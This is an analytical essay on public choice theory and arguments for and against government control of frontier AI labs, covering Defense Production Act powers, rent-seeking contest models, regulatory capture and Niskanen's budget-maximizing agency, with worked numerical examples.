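# Public choice arguments against state control of advanced AI, and their critics

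## What state control of AI means and what public choice theory claims

Public choice theory uses economic reasoning about incentives to explain the behavior of voters, politicians, officials and interest groups. It took shape in the United States around 1960, when a few scholars began to study government with the tools that economists already used on markets. Its conclusions are relevant to a current dispute over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which are built by companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The dispute is about whether the state should run frontier AI if it is dangerous, or decisive in war and trade, and whether the state would run it well. Someone may think that such a powerful technology belongs under public authority and still expect a government agency to manage it badly.

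### Degrees of control

State control means any arrangement in which government owns, runs or can direct the development of frontier AI. Ordinary regulation of private developers does not count. Six arrangements recur in the debate and are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What government gains | State control? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A look at a model before release, if the company agrees | No |
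| Mandatory licensing | Power to refuse or delay a model | No, if officials apply general rules; nearly, if they set terms company by company |
| Government shareholding | A share of profits, and sometimes votes | Only if the stake lets officials steer the company |
| Legal orders | Power to make a company serve the state first, or on the state's terms | Yes, where the order reaches what the company develops |
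| Full ownership | The company itself | Yes |
| Centralized project | One government-led program in place of competing labs | Yes |

American policy in mid-2026 was near the top of the table. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government a model before release. The process may be less voluntary than it looks, since several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access. A licensing body would have more control because it could stop a release, but it still would not choose what a lab builds next, just as a drug regulator does not choose which diseases a drug company studies.

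Shareholdings are harder to classify. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that any public stake sit in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes and no power over what a model may output. Such a stake is an investment. But Kalash also points to a conflict that arises even when the state has few votes. A state that owns part of a company may hesitate to investigate it, enforce liability rules against it or break it up, so the company can also influence the state.

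A government could take full ownership of one lab and leave its rivals in business, which would let voters and legislators compare the nationalized lab with the others. A centralized project, like the one former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has forecast, would replace or absorb the rivals, leaving no rivals to compare it with.

### Legal orders and the Defense Production Act

The main American law for compelling companies to act for national defense is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, fix prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. Congress let those powers lapse after the war, as Levin recounts in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), testimony from the Congressional Research Service. So the Act no longer contains a general power to seize a company. Its three surviving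 parts are Title I, which contains the power to compel companies, Title III, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII, which lets the government gather information from industry.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he thinks national defense needs, and to perform it ahead of its other work. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship to civilian buyers. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to build 30,000 ventilators.

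Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examined what an order under the Act could demand of an AI lab, after the Pentagon threatened to use it against that company. The mildest order would require the company to supply the government first, with the same model everyone else gets. Agencies routinely do this with other goods, and the law on it is settled. A stronger order would demand the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. The government can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, while the company can answer that it sells no such product to anyone. The most extreme order would require the company to retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like an order for a new product, and the default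 regulations let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply.

Only the demand for retraining clearly lets the state direct development, and it has the weakest legal basis. Rozenshtein adds that officials need not win in court if the threat alone changes what a company does, which matters more in practice than how the statute is read. Courts have had few chances to define the limits of the allocation power, because presidents have hardly used it since the Korean War.

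Congress has also broadened the Act's scope over the years by widening its definition of national defense. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the result as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties. In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). A bill before Congress would confine the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for the stopgap funding law that the president signed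 in September, gives the Act's expiry date as December 11, 2026.

### Soft nationalization

Ownership is a poor measure of control because governments can direct companies they do not own and own shares in companies they do not direct. Soft nationalization is growing government control over private AI developers through contracts, shareholdings, security rules and legal orders, without full ownership. Those who expect it argue that a government worried about national security wants particular things, such as secure model files, early access and a veto over certain customers. They reason that it can get each of these through a separate measure, without the expense and lawsuits of a takeover.

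The Cairo Review describes how the steps might follow one another in the United States. The government would first use reports and tests to see what labs are doing, then set conditions for permitting training runs and releases. Classified work and government claims on a lab's capacity would come next. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if all this failed, or after a crisis. This order is a forecast, and a government could stop at any step.

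An argument against government control of AI needs to specify which kind of control it means, because usage varies and the arrangements have quite different weaknesses. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, uses "soft" nationalization to mean shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, and treats it as carrying the same danger as outright ownership. But the objection that agencies run research badly applies to a centralized project and hardly at all to a passive 5 percent stake. Such a stake is open to a different objection, that a shareholder makes a poor regulator, which doesn't apply to a licensing body with no shares. Worries about lobbying apply to nearly every arrangement in the table, including licensing.

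### What public choice theory claims

The founding book of public choice theory is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economist James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, a lawyer by training. Buchanan and Tullock started from the individual, arguing that a state has no aims apart from those of the people who vote, legislate, lobby and administer, and that people's motives don't improve when they take a public job. Many economists of the time, by contrast, wrote as if government were a single benevolent planner. Once they had found a fault in a market, they recommended a tax or a public agency and assumed that officials would carry out the recommendation as written.

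Public choice theory assumes less about officials' motives than critics sometimes suppose. Buchanan and Tullock said that their logic did not depend on narrow self-interest. An official may care about the public, a career, a favorite program or an easy life. The theory claims that officials have goals of their own, and that the rules they work under determine how far pursuing those goals serves anyone else.

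One of their examples shows how waste can arise even when everyone votes sensibly. A hundred farmers share the cost of repairing the side roads to their farms and decide on repairs by majority vote. If a repair costs $1,000, each farmer pays $10. Fifty-one of them agree to vote for repairs to one another's roads. Together they pay $510 of each bill, and the other forty-nine pay $490. The coalition gains from any repair worth more than $510 to its members, so it will approve one worth $600, and the township as a whole loses $400.

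The book looks for a remedy in the rules for group decisions. In a group of *N* people, *K* must agree before the group can act. Each member risks an external cost, *C*(*K*), from decisions that others make against his wishes. This cost falls as *K* rises and reaches zero at *K* = *N*, where everybody has a veto. Each member also bears a decision cost, *D*(*K*), in time and bargaining, which rises with *K* and becomes very steep near unanimity. Someone choosing the rules in advance, without knowing which side of later votes he will be on, would pick the *K* that minimizes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*). The best *K* need not be a simple majority, and it is higher where a bad decision would hurt the losers greatly.

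An emergency power that lets one president direct a lab is at the far end of this scale, with *K* equal to 1. It can be used quickly, but it leaves everyone else exposed to one person's decisions. Supporters of state control can accept the formula and still argue that delay in an AI emergency would do more harm than a wrong order. The formula doesn't settle this because it doesn't put numbers on either harm.

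Later writers built theories of lobbying, voting and bureaucracy on the same base. Anthony Downs had already argued, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), that a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election that most people have little reason to study policy closely. These theories all conclude that the public's influence over what an agency does is indirect and weak at several stages.

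### Market failure, government failure and a fair comparison

The same technology can be subject to both market failure and government failure. Market failure occurs when private exchange gives a worse result for society than is attainable. For example, a lab that releases an unsafe model keeps the revenue but bears only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to be careful. Government failure occurs when state action, given the incentives and knowledge of those who carry it out, gives a worse result than an available alternative. For example, an agency might hide a dangerous fault in its own model to protect its budget.

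In *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that finding a flaw in a market does not by itself justify government action. He was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that competitive markets spend too little on invention, partly because inventors cannot capture the full value of their discoveries, and that government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz called the habit of comparing an existing institution with an ideal one the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing real institutions with each other.

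The choice between private development and state control of AI depends on how each would work in practice. Showing that one falls short of an ideal gives no information about whether the other would be better. Public choice theorists therefore can't support private AI just by listing wasteful agencies, and their opponents can't support state control just by listing reckless companies. The comparison is unusually difficult for frontier AI because private labs have a record at the frontier and no government-run project is known to have one. Evidence about state control has to come from other technologies, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

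### The dispute in December 2026

The frontier labs are still privately owned, but calls for public ownership now come from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent government stake in large AI companies, and the R Street Institute noted in June that senior Trump administration officials had held early talks with labs about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Trump described the aim as "almost a partnership with the American public", quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), which mocks Republicans for the idea. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. On the left, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes for their civic benefits, while *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for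 taking the whole industry from its owners. The proposals differ over whether the public should receive money, votes or direct control.

Four groups disagree over these proposals. Opponents of state control who draw on public choice theory expect lobbyists, politicians and agencies to steer a state AI program toward their own interests, and think this risk outweighs the faults of private labs. Advocates of state control argue that competing companies will risk other people's lives, and that no private owner should hold this much power. Critics of public choice theory dispute its account of motives, arguing that many officials want to serve the public, and say that governments often perform better than the theory predicts. The fourth group wants several private developers to keep competing under state regulation, so it has to explain why a regulator would escape the political pressures it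 fears under state ownership.

Public choice theorists and their critics disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe makes officials more careful or only more secretive, and whether ownership matters much after accounting for competition, contracts and budgets. They also interpret the history of nuclear weapons, space and public health differently, and disagree about whether it applies to AI at all. The most recent evidence is how governments have used their existing power over AI companies.

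## How interest groups could steer state-controlled AI

Public choice theorists expect well-organized groups to get more out of state-controlled AI than the public does. Officials would decide which company gets the contracts, where the data centers go and whether a model may give legal advice. Each decision would be worth a lot to a few people and very little to anyone else. The argument builds on work from the 1960s and 1970s about who lobbies, how much they spend and why officials give way.

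### Why small groups organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal. When a lobby wins a tariff, everyone in the industry benefits, including firms that contributed nothing. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so each does better by leaving the work to others. In a group with only a few members, one may gain so much that acting alone is worthwhile.

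If the US government overpaid an AI contractor by $1 billion, it would cost each of about 340 million Americans roughly $3. Anyone who spent an afternoon looking into it would use up time worth more than that. The contractor would gain enough to justify hiring a large staff of lawyers and lobbyists.

Olson supported the theory with figures on American trade associations, most of which were very small. Of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He argued that the large groups that do organize attract members with other benefits. Doctors joined the American Medical Association because it helped them defend malpractice suits and published journals they needed, and its political power was a by-product. Doctors therefore already have an organization that could lobby a state AI program about medical advice, while patients who would like cheap advice from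 a model have no comparable group.

A government can also create a lobby without meaning to. From 1914, the US federal government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would not fund an agent until the county had formed a farmers' association. These associations, called Farm Bureaus, formed a national federation that had 466,000 members by 1921 and became a powerful lobby for farm legislation. A government AI program that paid for regional computing centers might create a similar lobby that would defend the program whether or not it worked.

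Olson argued that single industries do well on narrow questions that few other people follow, such as a tax exemption, but that on broad national questions they face unions and other large organizations. He pointed out that American business had failed to stop progressive taxation. So his theory is little help in predicting whether Congress would nationalize the AI labs, which would be a highly public fight, but more help in predicting the hundreds of smaller decisions that would follow.

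Later theorists have qualified the claim about size. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) reviews models in which a larger group makes more effort in total, as long as each member's first small contribution takes almost no time or money. This condition holds for signing an online petition but not for hiring a specialist to follow a procurement decision for two years.

### The contest for a state contract

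A rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, and governments often create rents by granting a privilege such as a license or a monopoly. Rent-seeking means spending resources to win or keep a rent instead of producing something. Gordon Tullock described the idea in 1967 while puzzling over why economists' early estimates of monopoly's cost to society were so small. One estimate for the United States was 0.07 percent of national product.

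Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalled arguing that economists had counted the harm a monopoly does once it exists but had left out what firms spend to get it. A firm that could earn a $100 monopoly profit by spending $99 to force out its rivals would do so. An economist looking at its accounts would see a profit of $1 and conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered.

The economist Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which describes how firms in developing countries compete for import licenses rationed by officials. Some officials gave out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines might still find it profitable to build more. Other firms moved to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Krueger put the rents from Indian government controls at 7.3 percent of national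 income in 1964, and the rents from Turkish import licenses at about 15 percent of national product in 1968. She had no direct measure of what firms spent to win these rents.

As in her factory example, if a state program allocated scarce AI chips in proportion to each lab's existing data centers, a lab might build data centers partly to qualify for chips.

Tullock later turned the idea into a formula, which treats lobbying as a raffle. There are *n* rivals for a prize worth *V*. Each spends money to influence the decision and loses that money whether it wins or not. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if each dollar bought one ticket. If one lab spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, the lab's expected profit is

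*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The lab will keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Since the rivals are identical, they all spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting that into the equation gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

for each rival, and (*n* − 1)*V* / *n* for all of them together.

Suppose four labs compete for an exclusive government contract worth $10 billion to the winner. Each lab spends 3 × $10 billion / 16, or $1.875 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion. A one-in-four chance of $10 billion is worth $2.5 billion, so each lab's expected net gain is $625 million. All four would be better off if each spent a tenth as much, because their chances would stay the same. But then any one lab could gain by spending more.

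The $10 billion has to be profit beyond what the winner could earn elsewhere. If a $10 billion contract left the winner only $1 billion of such profit, the four labs would together spend $750 million.

Changing the assumptions changes the total a great deal. The table uses results that Hillman and Long derive or report.

| Contest for a $10 billion prize | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | $5 billion |
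| Four equal rivals | $7.5 billion |
| Ten equal rivals | $9 billion |
| Four equal rivals, with influence growing only as the square root of spending | $3.75 billion |
| Four equal rivals, with the highest spender certain to win | $10 billion on average |
| Two rivals, one valuing the prize at $10 billion and the other at $2 billion | About $1.7 billion |

The basic formula also assumes that the rivals know how many they are, choose their spending at the same time and don't mind risk. Real labs are unequal, since one that already does classified work has a head start, and an unequal contest usually attracts less spending because the weaker side holds back. Total spending could rise, however, if each lab also cares which rival wins if it loses, as the three firms competing for a defense contract do in the model in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*. A lab that feared one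 particular competitor would have more at stake than the value of the contract.

The formula also treats the spending as pure waste, and this assumption matters most for AI. Labs compete for government work partly by building better models, which benefit the public. The $7.5 billion figure fits a contest decided by persuasion alone. The more officials judge bids on tested performance, the less of the spending is wasted.

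### How officials come to serve an industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded that "as a rule" an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. He listed four favors that industries seek from government: cash, control over new rivals, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. For AI, these might be free computing time, a license that only large labs can afford, limits on openly downloadable models, and guaranteed prices for government work.

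Stigler thought that industries usually gained more from control over new rivals than from cash subsidies, because newcomers would arrive to share the subsidies. His best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that controlled American airline routes and fares. When he wrote, it had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

He also tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were starting to lose freight to them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mainly carried goods over long distances, and so had less to fear from trucks. Both results fit his theory. But limits were also looser in states with better roads, as they would be if legislatures simply wanted to protect their highways. The three factors together explained about half of the variation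 in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Other economists have since defended a milder version. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can protect the public and large companies at once. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big firms can afford far more easily than small ones. An AI safety test could also have both effects.

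Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) adds an explanation based on information. In its model, Congress relies on an agency to oversee an industry that knows its own business better than Congress or the agency does. The agency can help the industry by withholding from Congress what it learns. The industry's power grows with the gap between what it knows and what Congress knows, so the group willing to pay most does not automatically win.

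Congress can guard against capture by reducing what the industry stands to gain from it. It can use contracts that repay most of a firm's costs and leave it little extra profit to protect. But these contracts also give the firm less reason to save money, so a state AI program that relied on them could easily become expensive.

The information gap is wide in AI, where outsiders often depend on a lab to explain its own models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that officials in such technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies, even without corruption. It also grants that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited capable experts. Full state ownership would put many more experts on the public payroll, but Congress would still depend on them for information about the project that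 employs them.

### What changes when the state is the owner

Ball, who favors competing private certifiers over a single central regulator, worries that interest groups besides the AI labs would try to influence such a regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the strongest lobbies in America. A general-purpose AI regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure, which he calls a "legal chokepoint". For example, lawyers might ask for a rule that a licensed lawyer must review any legal document a model writes, and people who can't afford a lawyer would bear the cost.

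Interest groups have a right to argue their case, but Ball objects to their doing so before a technical agency. He thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly, whereas an agency would settle them as safety questions. Stigler earlier made a similar point when he wrote that regulation lets powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs.

Ball's argument is about a regulator of private companies, and state ownership would change it in several ways. A regulator normally has to issue a rule, which companies can challenge in court. An owner can instruct its managers directly, so a profession that won over the right official would face fewer obstacles. If the state ran the only frontier project, customers also couldn't turn to a rival lab whose managers had refused the same request. On the other hand, a state that earned money from its models would lose revenue by restricting them, so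 it would have a reason to resist that a regulator lacks. Teachers and lawyers would also have little reason to lobby a project confined to military work.

State ownership would also change who lobbies. If the state bought out a lab, the former shareholders would have no more profits to defend, but chip makers, power companies and construction firms would still want the lab's business, and members of Congress would want its data centers in their districts. If the state took only a partial stake, the remaining private shareholders would gain a powerful partner. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* argues that federal officials with billions invested in today's leading labs would have a motive to write rules that keep new competitors out. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, is itself the kind of organized interest Olson described, though that doesn't make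 its argument wrong.

Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute commentary against government control, draws on the later history of the Civil Aeronautics Board. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies it depends on. President Carter later put him in charge of the board. Kahn decided that the airlines' hold on the board was so strong that only abolishing the agency would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to do that.

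The example supports the claim that officials who control entry and prices tend to shelter existing firms. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, since a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for air safety by then. The outcome also counts against Stigler's "as a rule", because millions of passengers, each with little at stake, prevailed over a small, well-organized industry once a president and some determined officials took up their cause.

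On state ownership, Thierer cites reports by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that found many state-owned companies suffer from politically motivated interference and remain open to patronage. He also notes that the Trump administration recently used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The jobs there mattered greatly to one town, while the company's owners and customers bore the cost of keeping the plant open. A government with a similar stake in an AI lab could be asked to keep a data center open for similar reasons.

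### Objections to the interest-group argument

Companies spend far less on politics in Washington than Tullock's formula predicts. In 2003, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why American political spending is so small compared with the value of the policies at stake. Tullock had already noticed this gap.

Hillman and Long describe Tullock's two explanations for why interest groups spend so little on lobbying relative to the value of the favors they seek. First, voters and journalists punish open handouts, so politicians have to deliver favors in roundabout ways. Tullock's example was a city that runs nearly empty buses because it can't openly pay drivers for doing nothing. Second, most lobbying is for benefits that a whole industry shares, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay for it. The second explanation wouldn't apply to an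 exclusive AI contract, because the winner would keep all the benefits.

Low spending suggests that the formula overstates waste, but it doesn't show that lobbying is harmless. A company that gets a $10 billion favor for $10 million has wasted little, but the public has still lost the $10 billion. Low spending may also mean that money buys little because officials decide mostly on other grounds, such as votes or ideology. Either explanation fits the totals for political spending.

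Competing lobbies may also limit each other's influence. In the 1980s, the economist Gary Becker argued that pressure groups push policy toward the least wasteful options, because a more wasteful policy harms its losers more and so provokes stronger opposition. AI labs that want to sell legal advice would then counterbalance lawyers who want to ban AI from giving it. Hillman and Long object that Becker ignored what the groups spend on fighting each other. Becker also assumed that every group had managed to organize, but Olson's main point was that consumers usually don't.

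Daniel Carpenter and David Moss object that an agency isn't necessarily captured just because its decisions please an industry. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they ask for evidence that the industry meant to shift policy and acted on it, and that the shift harmed the public. By this standard, a state program giving every contract to one lab wouldn't be proof of capture, since that lab might have the best model.

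Much of the classic evidence falls short of this standard. Stigler's truck statistics are consistent with railroad influence, but they don't show what the railroads did. He found stronger evidence in a Texas and Louisiana rule that let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if they ran between stations and so competed with the railroad. For a state AI program, the comparable evidence would be records of a lab lobbying for exclusivity, or of officials turning down a better bid.

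Ball notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, which is a difficulty for his own side. Defenders of the public choice case can answer that no agency had the power to grant such barriers. That is plausible, and recent talks between labs and the White House about government shareholdings may be an early sign of change. But the claim that companies would seek barriers if an agency could grant them is still a prediction, and their past behavior mostly points the other way.

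Private labs lobby as well, usually for lighter rules, so the case against state control depends on showing that state control would make the problem worse. The number of people a lobbyist has to persuade may matter more than ownership. Hillman and Long note that rent-seeking is easier where one ruler and a small circle decide than where a group must win over whole committees. A centralized project whose director answers only to the president would therefore be more exposed to rent-seeking than one with several contractors, open bidding and votes in Congress. Those safeguards take time, and many supporters want a centralized project because they think it would be fast.

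## What budgets, blame and monopoly do inside a government agency

An agency can waste money and make poor decisions even if no lobby influences it. Officials usually know more about their agency's costs than the legislators who fund it, and they aren't allowed to keep the money they save. The economist William Niskanen, a former Defense Department analyst, built the best-known model of how these conditions affect an agency. He published it in a 1968 article and expanded it in the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

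### The budget-maximizing agency

In Niskanen's model, a legislature buys a service from a single agency, giving it one sum for a year's promised output instead of paying for each unit. The head of the agency wants the largest possible budget. Niskanen (1968) defended this assumption in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* by arguing that salary, reputation, power and even the ability to make changes in the public interest all grow with the budget, so an idealist would behave much like a careerist. The only limit on the budget is that it must cover the cost of the promised output.

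A hypothetical agency trains *Q* specialized AI models a year for the government. In millions of dollars, the models are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 20*Q* + *Q*², for a net gain of 80*Q* − 2*Q*². Each extra model adds less value than the one before, and costs more because the agency has to bid for scarce chips and engineers.

One more model is worth about 100 − 2*Q* and costs about 20 + 2*Q*, so the best output is *Q* = 20, where the two are equal. The agency, however, wants the largest budget. The legislature would pay at most the full value of the models, which rises until *Q* = 50. But the agency can't go past *Q* = 40, because beyond that the models would cost more than the legislature would pay.

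| Models trained | Value to the legislature | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The agency trains 40 models, the last of which costs about 100 and adds about 20 in value. It trains each one as cheaply as possible, but it trains so many that the public is no better off than if the agency didn't exist.

The result changes if costs are low. Suppose cheaper chips cut the cost to a flat 20 per model. The agency would then train 50 models for a budget of 2,500, although training them would cost only 1,000. Niskanen called this kind of surplus "fat". The agency would have no reason to tell anyone about it, or even to find out how large it was.

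Niskanen also compared an agency with a private monopoly, which matters for AI because some people want a public project in order to avoid a private monopoly. In his numerical example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units, a private monopoly 50 and an agency about 167. The monopoly would create about 75 percent of the total gain that competition would, and the agency about 55 percent. All of the gain from the agency would go to its suppliers of labor and materials. Niskanen therefore expected suppliers to defend an agency even when the public gained nothing from it.

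### What the legislature doesn't know

These results depend on the legislature not knowing the agency's costs. If Congress knew that 20 models cost 800, it could offer 800 for 20 models and refuse anything else. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, describes how an agency in the model gets around this. It finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of every smaller output. In the example, the agency would ask for slightly less than 2,400 to train 40 models and report that 20 models would cost 1,600 instead of 800. The smaller program would then look no better to Congress than no program.

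Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found this legislature very odd because it reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the agency choose, whereas real legislatures make the final decision themselves. Niskanen's explanation was that legislators who favor an agency's work tend to join the committee that oversees it, and this committee gives the full legislature a single proposal to accept or reject. Miller and Moe answered that research on Congress had often found its spending committees frugal, and that even if Niskanen was right about the committees, the legislature would be at fault for organizing itself that way. In their own model of the bargaining, an agency that wants a bigger budget doesn't necessarily produce too much. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objected that the oversupply result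 holds only if the agency can charge the legislature the full value of every unit.

The outcome also depends on what happens if Congress and the agency fail to agree. Niskanen's first model assumed that the program would end. Niskanen (1996), in *A Reassessment*, called this a serious mistake, because budget talks usually start from some base, often last year's budget. Suppose that refusing the agency's request would renew last year's order of 20 models for 800. Congress would then have a net gain of 800 by refusing, more than any larger program could give it.

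The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal tested this idea on school districts in Oregon and New York, where spending per pupil usually exceeded what the median voter wanted. In some districts, the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools running if voters rejected the proposed budget. These districts spent about 15 percent more per pupil than districts with an adequate fallback. Niskanen considered these studies probably the strongest evidence for his general approach. An AI project could gain the same advantage by persuading Congress that rejecting its budget would stop American work on AI while China's continued.

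### Rescues and the soft budget constraint

An agency can overspend even when Congress knows what everything costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state firms in socialist economies, where officials covered losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. He called the resulting expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to control costs, even before they need one.

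Each rescue may be sensible when it happens. Suppose a state lab proposes a training run that will cost $10 billion and bring $15 billion in benefits. After spending the $10 billion, its managers say they need another $10 billion to finish. Congress can't recover the first payment, so it weighs a further $10 billion against $15 billion in benefits, and pays. The country has spent $20 billion to get $15 billion in benefits. Managers who foresee this can win approval with a low estimate and correct it later.

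Congress could promise not to pay for cost overruns, but it would struggle to keep that promise for a project it had called vital to national security. A private lab that the armed forces relied on might also expect a rescue, although its investors could stop funding it without a vote in Congress.

### A contract for every district

Legislators have their own reasons to enlarge a program. In the township described earlier, a majority of farmers pushed part of the cost of their roads onto a minority. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, showed that overspending doesn't require a losing minority. If national taxes pay for local projects, each of *n* districts pays only 1/*n* of the cost of its own project. Its legislator therefore has reason to enlarge the project until one more unit is worth only 1/*n* of its cost to the district.

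Suppose ten districts each want a regional AI computing center, with the same value and cost formulas as before. A district that paid the whole bill would choose 20 units. A district that pays a tenth of it wants 100 − 2*Q* to equal (20 + 2*Q*)/10, which gives about 44.5 units. The center is then worth about 2,470 and costs about 2,875, a loss of 405. If all ten districts do this, each pays a tenth of the cost of ten centers, which is the full cost of one, so every district loses 405. A district that held back alone would save only a tenth of the cost it avoided and would still pay its share of the other nine centers.

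The full model counts local spending as a benefit too. In the notation of Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"*, a project of size *x* gives its district a net gain of

*b*(*x*) + *c*₁(*x*) − [*c*₁(*x*) + *c*₂(*x*)]/*n* − *c*₃(*x*)

Here *b* is the project's benefit, *c*₁ is money spent inside the district, *c*₂ is money spent elsewhere, and *c*₃ is harm to the district, such as higher local prices. Wages for building a data center are a cost to the country, but the district's representative can present them as an achievement.

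*The government has no business in AI*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the same reasoning to government-run AI. It expects the location of data centers to depend on which legislators have the most power, and politicians to add conditions such as union labor or American-made equipment. It also notes that some legislators might fight to keep a data center out of their districts. The full model also allows this, because a center that pushed up local electricity prices would have a large *c*₃, all of which the district would bear.

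The evidence on total spending doesn't support the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that larger legislatures spend more because each district bears a smaller share of the cost. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined thirty studies and found no robust effect in either direction. It found moderate support for the theory in single-chamber legislatures and upper houses. But all four studies that compared places just above and just below a threshold for adding seats, one of the better ways to isolate cause and effect, found that more legislators meant less spending. The theory permits either result. In the paper's simulations, projects grew or shrank as districts multiplied, depending on how much economic harm taxation was assumed to cause.

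These studies don't test whether a particular district wants too large a project when others pay for it. The size of Congress would stay the same if it funded a state AI project, so the mixed results are little help in predicting where the data centers would go or how large they would be.

### Lopsided blame

Officials may also be too cautious. An official who approves an AI model that then contributes to a disaster will face hearings and may be fired. If an official delays a model that would have saved lives, the people it would have saved usually don't know this, so they can't complain. Critics of drug regulators have long made this argument about slow approvals.

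Suppose releasing a state-built medical model would bring benefits *B*, with a probability *p* of an accident that does harm *H*. Release is in the public interest if *p* × *H* is less than *B*. The official who decides gets credit *g* for a successful release and suffers a personal loss *L* after an accident, so the official approves only if *p* × *L* is less than *g*. The two tests give the same answer in every case only if credit and personal loss are in the same proportion as benefit and harm.

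If a release would bring $10 billion in benefits and carry a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion, so the public should want the release. An official who gets almost no credit for it would still refuse.

A bias toward caution might be welcome with a technology whose worst accidents could be irreversible. A private lab has the opposite bias because it bears only part of the harm. But officials escape blame if nobody learns of an accident, so lopsided blame encourages concealment as well as caution, and concealment would be easiest in a classified project.

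### Losing the rivals

A legislature can judge what an agency's work should cost by comparing it with similar work done elsewhere. Suppose two labs train comparable models, one for $2 billion and the other for $5 billion. Overseers would ask the more expensive lab to explain the difference. If a centralized project had absorbed the cheaper lab, overseers would have no reason to think $5 billion was too much. Without rivals, the agency would have more of the private knowledge about costs on which Niskanen's model depends.

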